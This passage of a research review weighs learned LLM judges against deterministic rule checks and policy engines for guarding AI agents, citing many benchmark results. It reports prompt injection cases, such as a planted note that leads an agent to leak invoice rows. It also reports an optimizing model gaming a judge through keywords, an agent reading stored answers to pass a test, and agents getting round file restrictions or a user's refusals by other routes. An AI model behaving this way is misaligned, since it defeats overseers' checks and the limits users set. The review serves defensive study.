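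But the deterministic checks on routes, formats and capabilities used only part of the available information. Each case in AgentLeak, a test set about confidential records, came with a list of fields and values that the agents must not disclose. The semantic checks received this information through the policy. In one case, they blocked a draft letter that contained a social security number and asked the recipient to remember it. A program could search every outgoing message for the forbidden numbers, although it would miss values that an agent had described in words. The deterministic checks lowered the attack success rate in AgentLeak only from 23.1% to 22.8%, but this is little evidence of how well such a search would work.

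### Rules that read only the command

Yang compared learned judges directly with coded rules, after first trying to improve the rules. AgentTrust inspects each command or other action that an agent proposes, and can allow it, attach a warning, send it to a human, or block it. Its 170 rules match dangerous patterns in the action. Yang tested them on 189 actions collected separately from the rules, and a second person relabelled the actions without seeing the original labels. Yang also wrote rules for cloud systems, using separate development examples of the same kinds of threat.

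| Method | Correct verdicts | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 48.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| With the added rules | 56.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 5.7% | 31.0% |

The three strongest judges gave correct verdicts on 83.6% to 85.2% of the actions, and even the weakest gave more correct verdicts and missed fewer dangerous actions than the improved rules. The difference is large, although a test of 189 actions is small. The percentages imply that 87 of the actions were dangerous. No judge missed more than 10 of these, while the original rules missed 46 and the improved rules missed 29.

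Yang argues that rules can't detect intent, citing three categories in which the added rules left accuracy unchanged, at 29% for databases, 59% for monitoring and 50% for software packages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86%, 78% and 80% on the same categories.

The results for the other categories weaken this argument. Yang also classes network traffic and software deployment as intent-dependent, yet the added rules raised accuracy from 52% to 65% on the first and from 36% to 48% on the second. If rules couldn't handle intent-dependent categories, these two shouldn't have improved. The eight categories average about 24 actions each, however, so a few actions can change a category's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

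Rules sometimes beat judges. On a separate set of 630 actions from the benchmark for the earlier version of AgentTrust, the rules alone were correct 95.4% of the time and the best judge alone 91.0%. Yang had patched the rules with this kind of test in mind. So rules can do very well on the kinds of cases their author has studied and still do badly on a new collection.

Yang's earlier version of AgentTrust also shows that adding a judge can make a system worse. Yang reported that the rules alone were 95.0% accurate on a 300-action test. When a judge also reviewed every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and the stricter of the two verdicts stood, accuracy fell to 88.0%. The judge caught more dangerous actions, but the share of harmless actions flagged rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

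The newer version consults the judge only when the rules haven't settled the matter. The judge can make the verdict stricter if its stated confidence is above a threshold, but it can never make the verdict more lenient. On the 630 actions, the best judge in this arrangement raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3% and cut missed danger from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the share of harmless actions flagged stayed at 2.1%.

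It's hard to tell how much of this improvement came from calling the judge less often. The earlier version used a DeepSeek judge, and DeepSeek produced by far the most false positives in the later 189-action test. Yang also changed the test set, chose the thresholds by hand, and reported the best of four judges.

On the 189 unfamiliar actions, the more restrained judge was about 78% accurate when combined with the rules and about 85% accurate when it decided alone. Because it can only make the rules' verdicts stricter, it can't correct their false alarms, and the rules flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions in this set. An office that adds this kind of judge to a poor set of rules will keep all the delays those rules cause.

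### Rules that know more than the command

The main objection to these comparisons is that rules about a command's wording or a message's route poorly represent deterministic checks in general, because code can also read the company's own records, as Sankar and colleagues' engine does.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The command "cancel booking 4127" is the same whether or not the fare allows cancellation, but code that looks up the fare can decide correctly every time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) evaluates such checks, which read the database before the agent may change it. When a cheap model acted as the agent without these checks, 78% of the observed failures left the records incorrect without an error message. The checks can reliably prevent a known class of forbidden changes, but they add little where the tools already refuse those changes.

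*NOMOS* describes a closer comparison between code and a judge doing the same job. In 250 simulated conversations with an airline's customers, a model checked every proposed change to the records, which took 347 model calls. The agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, which didn't differ significantly from their rate with coded checks. The conversations took 74% longer with the model, while the code needed about three microseconds per decision. This result doesn't establish that the two were equally good, and it concerns completed tasks, not prevented harm. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer the judge, which used much more time and computation than the code.

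In the MAS-Guard evaluation, Kachuee and colleagues also tested their own version of Fides, an information-flow system that keeps untrusted data away from the planner. This code-based defense was much stronger than MAS-Guard's deterministic checks. It lowered the overall attack success rate from 27.1% to 8.2%, about as much as the local judges did on their own. The rate was 1.2% on ACIArena, compared with 11.0% for the complete MAS-Guard, and 0% on AgentLeak, compared with 5.0%. The Fides version also met the utility requirement on both of these test sets.

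Fides did badly on ASB, a test set that includes attacks in the user's own message. There, 39.3% of attacks succeeded against Fides, compared with 13.2% against MAS-Guard. Hiding tool output doesn't help when the harmful instruction is in the user's request. Fides also completed only 49.1% of OverThink's harmless questions, compared with 81.3% for the unprotected agent, probably because Fides hides the documents the questions are about. Across all six test sets, Fides's completion rate was 43.3%, about five points below MAS-Guard's.

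These results suggest that code can contribute substantially to stopping attacks. The code in the eight-way comparison contributed little, but Fides, which has a different design, removed most of the successful attacks in the same test environment. Fides also uses an isolated model to read the hidden data, but its protection doesn't depend on any model recognising an attack.

With stronger code in place, a judge may be most useful for allowing actions that the rules would wrongly block. *ToolFence* (2026) reports an experiment in which code checks each action against a prepared list of what the task permits, and a judge considers requests to go beyond that list. The attack success rate fell from 45.4% without protection to 5.1%, with 0.9 judge calls per task. When a judge instead had to approve every action, 7.0% of attacks succeeded, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks, and the runs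 took about twice as long. The difference between 5.1% and 7.0% is small, but the extra judging did not improve safety.

*ToolFence* also tests what each part contributes. Removing the rules on what a tool call may contain let the attacker's values through, so those rules provided much of the security. The judge's approvals mainly made up for omissions in the prepared list. Without these approvals, the system blocked too many legitimate steps.

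*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that guards coding agents by controlling their requests to the operating system, and it uses a judge even more sparingly. In an average task without an attack, the judge decided only 7.8 of 28,167 requests, or about 0.03%. Without the judge, however, the fixed rules blocked every attempt to save changes to a file, and in 19.14% of the runs the agent eventually stopped trying to use its tools. A better set of rules might permit the right files in advance, so this experiment shows only what the judge adds to these particular rules.

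*NEXUS* (2026) describes another system for guarding agents, which detected unsafe actions mainly through coded rules and inspection of the tool calls' arguments. A learned risk score helped mainly with choosing the response. It raised the share of correct choices among four possible responses by 27.3 percentage points, largely by changing 35 cases from "ask for confirmation" to "block". Each of the 35 contained a single critical violation. It seems a programmer could make the same change with one more rule, "block any critical violation", although that rule might also block cases where asking the user would have been right.

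### Who should overrule whom

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a judge should be able to advise but not to overrule a refusal made by deterministic code. Wahi bases the argument on months of running systems that automatically improve prompts for reviewing contracts and code. One model proposes changes to a prompt, and the system keeps those that score better, but a change can raise the score without improving the work.

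In one case, the optimizing model found that a judge of written explanations favoured certain keywords. It told the agent to put them in every answer, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding problems. The optimizing model wasn't malicious and nobody had pointed it at the weakness. It found the weakness through repeated attempts to raise the score.

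The judges also made mistakes without any such pressure. One gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the program kept using up memory until it crashed. A human expert gave it 1. Another judge called code "defensive" when it silently discarded every error. Wahi rewrote the instructions for this kind of judge over four rounds, but its scores exactly matched the reference scores no more often than before. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised the match rate from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 programs, so the match rate only partly measures agreement with humans.

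Some of the worst failures came from code. In an early version, a model replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, and a program silently filled in a 3 for each missing score. Because 3 was closer on average to the reference scores than the judge's usual scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt as its best. Better judgment from the model wouldn't have fixed the code that filled in the missing scores.

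Wahi's current design puts simple coded checks before the judge. They limit how many examples and edits a change may add, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still has a valid format. The system rejects any change that fails a check, and the judge grades the rest. The system then tries the new prompt on test cases and reverts to the old one if the pass rate falls.

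Over about 50 rounds of changes, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions. The most informative are six changes that the judge approved but the system later reverted because they made the results worse. One of them lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge could read a change but couldn't tell how a model would behave after it, which measuring the outcome showed. This measurement isn't fully deterministic, though, because in several of Wahi's test sets another model decides whether an answer passes.

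The other seven are weaker evidence for the rule. Five failed the coded checks before the judge graded them, so nobody knows whether it would have approved them. Two of those five added more than the one example per change that the code allowed, but the optimizing model's instructions allowed three. The sixth was the placeholder incident, which, by Wahi's account, a human auditor caught. In the seventh, an agent read the stored answers and so passed a test case that no honest answer could pass. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

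Wahi keeps the judge because some decisions depend on facts that the coded checks don't have. For example, a change might add a maximum contract length of 12 months. This is a useful rule if the number comes from a professional standard, but memorisation if the model inferred it from three test cases that happened to fail. As with Yang's identical commands, the wording is the same in both cases, so the judge also needs information about where the number came from.

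The other studies barely tested Wahi's point about pressure, so they don't contradict it. Kachuee and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, and Yang used fixed lists of actions. Nobody rewrote the attacks after learning which ones the judges approved. A fraudster who can keep sending invoices to the office is more like Wahi's optimizing model, so the success rates in those studies may overstate how well the office's judge would do.

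But Wahi's rule would have made Moutesidis's agent worse, because the reviewing model could not have restored the three genuine findings that the always-on filters had wrongly dismissed. A wrong rejection does less harm in Wahi's system, where the model drafts another change and tries again, than in a security report, where the reader never learns about the vulnerability. Wrongly holding a payment costs the office a few dollars of staff time, while wrongly releasing one can cost it the whole amount, so if the code refuses a payment, that refusal should stand until the manager has looked at it.

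## Experiments on learned planners behind deterministic checks

Suppose the office's code decides which payments go out, and the office then buys a better planner. The new planner should complete more tasks, but it may not make the office any safer, because the code would have stopped a forbidden payment from either planner. Experiments support the view that a better planner behind a deterministic check adds utility rather than safety, but only for the harms that the check covers, and many harms fall outside it.

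### When the check does the protecting

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim by keeping the planner's proposals the same and changing only the check. The check is a gate that records which files an agent used to make each new file. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, then ask to email the report. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, but the gate can block the email because its records link the report to the raw rows.

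An agent running a small Llama model proposed a forbidden action in 58 of 120 attack runs. It carried one out in 52 runs without the gate and in 6 with it. Both versions replayed the same run up to the first critical step, so the planner was equally susceptible to the attacks in both, and the gate accounts for the whole difference. The gate also reduced completed harmless runs from 104 to 100 out of 120.

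Sankar and colleagues instead kept the check fixed and varied the planner, putting their policy engine, LeanGuard, in front of five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One set of trials used τ²-bench, which simulates customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes to records, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Better planners made fewer. The smallest model broke the rules in 3.6% of its conversations and the largest in 1.1%.

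With LeanGuard, the rate was zero for all five. This was almost guaranteed, because the count uses LeanGuard's own rules. A better planner could no longer improve safety on these rules, but it could still complete more tasks. Among the four models from the same release, the share of tasks completed under LeanGuard rose from 45.3% for the smallest to 83.1% for the largest.

### What missing permissions cost

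The second set of trials, the read-only ones mentioned earlier, used DTap, a platform for testing attacks on agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in data fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The averages hide large differences between types of work:

| Type of work | Harmless tasks completed without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard | Direct attacks successful without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
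|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Operating-system files | 22.2% | 3.0% | not tested | not tested |

Most of the harmless telecom tasks only required reading, which the policy allowed, so LeanGuard did not reduce the agent's usefulness there. A travel agent, by contrast, is much less useful if it can't make bookings.

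Sankar and colleagues recorded LeanGuard's first intervention in each of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard but failed with it. In 992 of them, it refused to register a medical patient, and most later steps failed because the patient didn't exist. In another 810, the task needed a change that nobody had authorised, such as a trade, a case note or an email. These two groups account for 94% of the failures. In 67 others, LeanGuard couldn't determine what a call would do, as with an order to buy shares at an unstated price.

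A better planner could do little about this. Without LeanGuard, the largest model completed 74.9% of harmless tasks and the smallest 20.2%. With it, they completed 18.1% and 10.3%. If the office paid for a better planner, it would lose most of the benefit under a policy like this one.

The missing permissions also make the protection look better than it would be in normal use. A policy that allowed legitimate bookings might also allow some harmful ones, and the DTap trials didn't test such a policy. The rates exclude runs that the platform couldn't score, 1,832 with LeanGuard and 1,336 without it.

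### What happens after a refusal

When the policy permits a way to finish the task, the planner still has to find it. On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial, from which the agent learns only that its call did not run, with feedback that includes the broken rule and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

After a bare denial, agents often retried the same action. Adding feedback to the denial reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and got the action allowed more often, in 48 of 526 cases (9.1%) with feedback compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) without it. The smallest model did this only five times with either kind of denial, so feedback may be of little use to a planner that can't act on it.

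The effect on completed tasks is less certain. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with feedback. Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with bare denials, but chance could explain the overall difference (*p* = 0.13). The largest model did worse with feedback. However, in 35 of the 43 tasks that it completed only with bare denials, it received no denials, and therefore no feedback, during the feedback run.

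Code can sometimes correct a refused call without the model. Sankar and colleagues built a search that tries up to 32 changes to the call's arguments. It returns a change only if it meets a written test for preserving the user's intent and comes with a proof that the policy allows the new call. They ran the search afterwards on the 1,613 policy denials from the trials, which needed different kinds of correction:

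| What the denied call needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| Different argument values | 252 |
| A different tool | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

The search found a correction for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, usually within a few milliseconds. Of these corrections, 64 would have sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 would have charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The agents never received the corrections, so it is unknown how many more tasks the agents would have completed with them.

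The 88 corrections cover about 5% of denials, which suggests that a learned planner is hard to replace at this step. But the search only edits arguments. A stronger program could also identify the customer before every change and send a standard confirmation form whenever the policy requires approval. These additions would address many of the 483 denials that needed an earlier step or the customer's approval. Rules for choosing the right tool for the customer's problem would be much harder to write.

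### Fewer approvals under the same rules

A system can also send a refused action to a person for approval. Completion rates alone don't reveal how often an agent needs this help, so Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, proposed two measures. Let *v* be the number of times an agent needs a person during a task. The *approval load* is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes. *TCR@k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals, is

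TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / (all tasks)

Suppose the office gives its agent five tasks. One is the emailed ten-item to-do list from earlier. The manager can either approve each action separately or endorse the whole list once.

| Task | Approvals if the manager approves each action | Approvals if the manager endorses the email |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the print shop | 0 | 0 |
| Find a free afternoon | 0 | 0 |
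| Book the courier named in an email | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out the ten-item list | 10 | 1 |
| Reconcile the accounts (agent fails) | not counted | not counted |
| Approval load | 11 | 2 |
| TCR@0 | 40% | 40% |
| TCR@1 | 60% | 80% |

Endorsement cuts the load from 11 to 2 but leaves TCR@0 unchanged, because the list still needs one answer from the manager. The load can also be misleading by itself, because an agent that failed the ten-item list would have a load of only 1.

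Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test Prudentia, a planner built on Fides, the information-flow system described earlier. Both systems enforce the label rules with the same code. Fides does not give its planner these rules, whereas Prudentia gives its planner both the rules and the labels on its data. Before Prudentia's planner opens a hidden piece of untrusted text, its instructions require it to explain why it needs the text and what it will do next. It can also request endorsements.

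The results on AgentDojo, averaged over five repetitions, depend heavily on the model:

| Model | Completed with any number of approvals (Fides / Prudentia) | Completed with no approvals (Fides / Prudentia) | Approval load (Fides / Prudentia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% / 61.4% | 50.3% / 42.5% | 7.8 / 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 64.3% / 69.8% | 50.1% / 59.1% | 18.8 / 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 75.7% / 73.2% | 53.2% / 59.4% | 36.8 / 19.2 |
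| GPT-5 | 78.9% / 80.0% | 57.1% / 72.7% | 41.3 / 7.3 |

In the paper's headline results, Prudentia completed 9 percentage points more tasks without approvals with o3-mini and needed 1.9 times fewer approvals with o4-mini. The gains were much larger with GPT-5, at about 16 points and 5.7 times. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than Fides and completed fewer tasks without them. Knowing the rules seems to help only planners that are good enough to take them into account.

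Endorsement can't explain the improvement in tasks completed with no approvals, because asking for an endorsement counts as needing a person. That part of the gain came from better planning, but Prudentia cost more, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for Fides.

No attack succeeded against either system in these tests, so the planner's measured benefit is autonomy, not safety. However, Kolluri and colleagues had no real person review requests and instead assumed that the person would approve every legitimate request and stop every malicious one.

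### Letting code do more of the planning

In the studies described so far, a model made the plan and code checked it. *SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes training schedules for runners, gives most of the planning to code as well. A model turns a request such as "50 km a week, five runs, one fast session" into settings. A program called a *solver* then searches for a schedule that meets a list of constraints, including a weekly distance limit and a ban on hard sessions on consecutive days.

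Chen and colleagues tested five models on 400 request-runner pairs in three setups. In the first, the model received the safety rules in its instructions and wrote the schedule itself. In the second, it could write and run its own planning code. In the third, it used the solver. Another model scored how well each schedule followed the request.

| Method | Schedules that obeyed every safety rule | Average score for following the request |
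|---|---|---|
| Model writes the schedule | 79.1% | 69.2 |
| Model writes its own code | 97.6% | 80.3 |
| Model uses the solver | 100% | 81.5 |

With the solver, safety was 100% for every model, so a better model could improve only how well the schedule matched the request. GPT-5 scored highest on this, at 87.3. The other four models scored between 78.7 and 82.1, and GPT-4.1-mini slightly outscored the larger GPT-4.1, so the scores only loosely fit Chen and colleagues' description of them as rising with model capability.

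How much the solver improved safety also depended on the model it was paired with. When Qwen3.5 wrote schedules by itself, only 62.0% followed the rules. GPT-5 broke them in about one schedule out of 400, and in none when it wrote its own code. For these five rules and these requests, a strong enough planner was almost as safe without the solver. But the solver's result follows from how it works, whereas 400 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%.

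"Safety" here means obeying the written rules. A runner who mentions a recent stress fracture could get a schedule that obeys all of them and is still dangerous, unless the model turns the injury into a lower distance limit. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, because they included only requests that the solver could satisfy safely. The rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. The paper's safety standard allows two hard sessions a week, while the instructions that describe the solver to the model allow only one.

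Code can't replace a learned planner as easily when nobody can list the possible actions in advance. That is often true after a cyberattack, when a security team has to contain the attack, preserve evidence, remove the attacker and restore services. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a planner for this work that can withhold a recommendation.

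At each step, a model proposes three actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each one. Code then measures how closely the predictions agree:

*λ* = exp[ −(*β*/*N*) × Σ (*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)² ]

Here *N* is the number of proposals, *Tᵢ* is the predicted time remaining after proposal *i*, *T̄* is the average prediction, and *β* is a constant that Hammar and colleagues set to 0.9. If *λ* is above 0.9, the system recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, collects feedback on its preferred action, and tries again.

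This threshold is so strict that, if the predictions are whole numbers, the system acts only when all three are identical. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 steps give *λ* = 0.55, and even 10, 10 and 11 give only 0.82, so the system abstains in both cases. Identical predictions can still be wrong, especially since they all come from the same model.

Hammar and colleagues chose the threshold using 100 examples in which the preferred action was a *hallucination*, meaning that it would not shorten the expected recovery time. They proved that if future hallucinations resemble those examples, the system will act on at most 5% of them. Hallucinations could still make up more than 5% of the actions it recommends. The limit might also fail if an attacker can write misleading entries into the system logs, since this could produce cases unlike the examples.

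The planner was tested on 25 incidents. Removing its option to abstain raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 6%. The complete system averaged 12.02 actions to recover, compared with 16.21 for the best of three much larger models. The comparison gave the system an advantage, because its model had been trained for incident response and, whenever it abstained, was told what was right or wrong with its preferred action.

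It isn't obvious whether this improvement counts as utility or safety, because the hallucination rate doesn't separate hallucinated actions that only waste time, such as fixing a flaw that doesn't exist, from those that shut down a healthy service. But when the task is to stop an attack, a better planner can directly prevent harm by finishing sooner. Ransomware, for example, may encrypt more machines during every minute of delay.

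The obvious deterministic substitute is a *playbook*, a fixed list of responses to each type of incident. Hammar and colleagues argue that playbooks are often vague, out of date and over 40 pages long. They didn't test a playbook on the 25 incidents, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would beat a good one.

### Harms that the policy leaves out

Incident response is one exception to the idea that planners add only utility. A more common exception is when the check doesn't cover a harm, because whether that harm happens then depends on the planner's behaviour.

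In the DTap trials, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, and none of them used a tool call that changed anything. In 158 of them, LeanGuard hadn't allowed any tool calls. The harm was in the agent's reply, which LeanGuard doesn't check. For example, an agent asked for passport details under a false pretext. Sankar and colleagues separately measured attacks that needed only a reply from customer-service and travel agents. With LeanGuard running, these succeeded 14.8% of the time against the smallest model and 48.3% against the largest model from the same release. They succeeded 27.8% of the time against the 27-billion-parameter model, which came from a later release. The choice of planner therefore made a large difference to safety, and the more capable planner was often less safe.

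Better planners can also be safer in cases like these. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of models that plan physical actions, reports that the strongest models resolved substantially more of the hazards they encountered. Gemini resolved about 70%, still far too few for a kitchen robot.

Agents' ordinary mistakes may matter more than attacks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them, such as deleting files it was supposed to archive. Prompt injection played a part in only 21. Public reports are not a random sample, and people probably notice a deleted folder more often than a stolen password. Still, information-flow control is designed for the 21 injection cases, but a planner that correctly interprets instructions such as "archive" would help with many of the 130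 wrong actions.

Code can prevent some of these mistakes too. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules inside the operating system, where it can observe what a program does. The system stopped 78 of 106 unsafe tasks before the harm was complete. In the other 28, the agent finished the unsafe action without triggering any rule. The rules also interfered with 16% of the safe tasks. Broader rules might therefore stop more harm, but they would probably block more legitimate work.

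A resourceful planner can make an incomplete check less effective. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the software restricted the agent's built-in file tools but not its general command line. An agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could run a delete command instead. The persistence that helps an agent recover from a refusal on τ²-bench can also help it bypass a restriction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an agent that continued with another approach after a user refused several of its requests. The user couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit.

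### People who approve everything or switch the check off

Prudentia's results assume a perfect reviewer. Hossain and colleagues tested how well people review by asking 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, which gives only a short description of the next action. They approved 32.5% when the prompt also included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. They approved 24.2% when the prompt used the same facts to state the consequence directly, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, though the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

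The better, more detailed prompt took longer to read, with a median of 33.2 seconds per decision compared with 16.3. A planner that asks less often could improve safety by leaving time for the detailed prompt. With o4-mini, Fides needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia 19.2. Reading 36.8 short prompts would take about 10 minutes and reading 19.2 detailed ones just under 11, so the office could get much more careful reviews for roughly the same effort. However, this calculation combines two unrelated experiments, and people who rarely encounter an attack may read less carefully than volunteers who encounter one in every other request.

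Asking fewer questions may not help unless the prompts also improve. Suppose an attacker plants ten harmful actions in an email, and the manager approves 55% of requests. Asking about each action separately lets through an average of 5.5. Asking the manager to endorse the whole email gives the same average, because there is a 55% chance that all ten go ahead. The single question would work better if the manager would tire by the tenth prompt, but worse if the manager would have become suspicious by the third.

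In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. Zhong and colleagues also found that restrictive rules can lead people to remove the protection. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

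A planner that completes more work within the rules gives users less reason to switch off the check. Suppose they switch off a check like LeanGuard in one session in five. Using the direct attack rates from DTap, the overall attack success rate would be 0.8 × 5.9% + 0.2 × 57.9% = 16.3%. If a better planner reduced switch-offs to one session in twenty, the rate would fall to 8.5%, even though neither the check nor the planner resisted attacks any better. The switch-off rates are invented, and none of these experiments measured how a planner affects them.

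The check can also be designed to interrupt less. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of what changed and can undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Here the planner added safety because code gave it accurate information and a way to correct its mistakes. The approach doesn't work for a leaked password, but the office could similarly let the agent check the evening payment queue suggested earlier before anything reaches the bank.

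## Experiments in which a model writes the rules

People wrote or corrected most of the policies in the experiments so far, including LeanGuard's. That takes skill, and a policy with gaps or needless bans limits even a good planner. A model could write the rules instead, and ordinary code could enforce them.

The office could have a model turn the staff handbook into rules once, and ask the accountant to review them. It could have the model draft new rules for every request, before the agent starts work. Or it could add a rule whenever a judge catches a new kind of fraud. These options differ mainly in who can find a mistake before the code enforces it.

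### A policy drafted once

The Cedar pipeline that Mondl and colleagues built drafts its rules in advance. They tested it on agents that handle medical records. First, a program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a *schema*, a list of the actions and data fields that rules may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy. Cedar's own software checks the draft for problems, including fields outside the schema and rules that have no effect, and the model can retry up to three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the rules with the original prose.

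Enforcement is *fail-closed*, so the agent's action doesn't run if the policy engine hits an error. But the policy starts with a rule that allows every action, and the other rules forbid particular ones, so a harmful action is allowed if the model didn't write a rule against it. If the system has no information about whether the user confirmed a change to a patient's record, one rule blocks the change, but another rule about the same confirmation doesn't apply.

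Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the finished policy. The written policy had 88 rules, of which another research team had coded 23 by hand, and the Cedar version covered more of them. This table counts only runs in which the agent tried to change a record:

| Agent's setup | Ordinary runs blocked | Adversarial runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic web tools | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
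| Purpose-built tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Purpose-built tools and the hand-coded rules | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The policy blocked all 99 adversarial runs, but it also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary ones. A single rule forbidding every change would have done about the same. Some of these blocks may be correct, because the written policy requires the user to confirm each change and the recorded agents may rarely have asked. The two confirmation rules fired more often than any others, 416 times each. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules cover, not how much work an agent can finish under them, so the results don't show that the policy distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

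Some of the rules are clearly too strict. Claude Opus 4.7 copied restrictions from the hand-coded system, including one that blocks any medical order whose stated priority isn't "stat", meaning immediate. That rule fired 280 times. Another rule blocks "stat" orders unless the user asked for urgency. Together they let an agent place a routine order only if it leaves the priority blank. A search for syntax errors and impossible conditions wouldn't catch the problem, because both rules are valid Cedar and some orders satisfy both, but a nurse reading the two rules together probably would.

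Mondl and colleagues warn, based on field testing, that rules this narrow lead developers to switch the protection off.

### What catches a bad draft

Software can find many drafting errors without interpreting the policy. *NOMOS* describes a model that turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that look up the user, so nobody could authenticate. The paper's compiler found similar structural errors in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop by comparing each rule with the tool definitions. Without that step, most of the rules that remained would not have worked. A larger model still made some of the same mistakes.

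Replaying old runs catches rules that are too strict. One draft rule looked sound but refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had completed their tasks correctly. The office could run the same test on last year's payments to find rules that block ordinary work. The test would not reveal a missing rule, because last year's payments may not include the fraud that the rule should stop. *ActGov* (2026) therefore uses harmless runs to find rules that are too strict and successful attacks to find missing conditions.

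Finding a rule with the wrong meaning requires an independent statement of what the policy should mean. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) divides that statement into pieces small enough to review one at a time. In the paper's example, a musician lets band members download an unreleased album. A model proposes a condition for each sentence of the policy request, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, compares the condition with the sentence. Code combines the approved conditions into a minimum that the policy must allow and a maximum that it may allow. Another model call writes the policy, and a verifier searches all possible access requests for one that breaks these limits. If the verifier finds one, the model receives it as a counterexample and tries again.

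AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

The verifier can't correct a mistake in what the reviewer approved. Suppose the schema records that a user has the role "band member" but not which band they belong to. The policy then lets members of any band download the album, and every later check passes. Vatsa and colleagues note that a reviewer has to catch this when approving the schema. In the office, a similar mistake would be a field that records whether "a manager" approved a payment, but not whether that manager was responsible for the budget.

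Reviewers can also miss small differences in wording. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a rule that allows access to "project-\*" when the intended policy covered only "project-data/\*". A plain list of what each version allows would make the difference easier to see.

Models can reduce how much people have to read. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model and some coded checks compared extracted rules with 714 policy sentences and flagged 75 sentences for a person to review, which included 26 of the 31 real errors. The coded checks were especially useful when no rule had been extracted from a sentence, because the judging model then had nothing to assess. A person reading only the flagged sentences would read about a tenth of the total but miss the other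 five errors.

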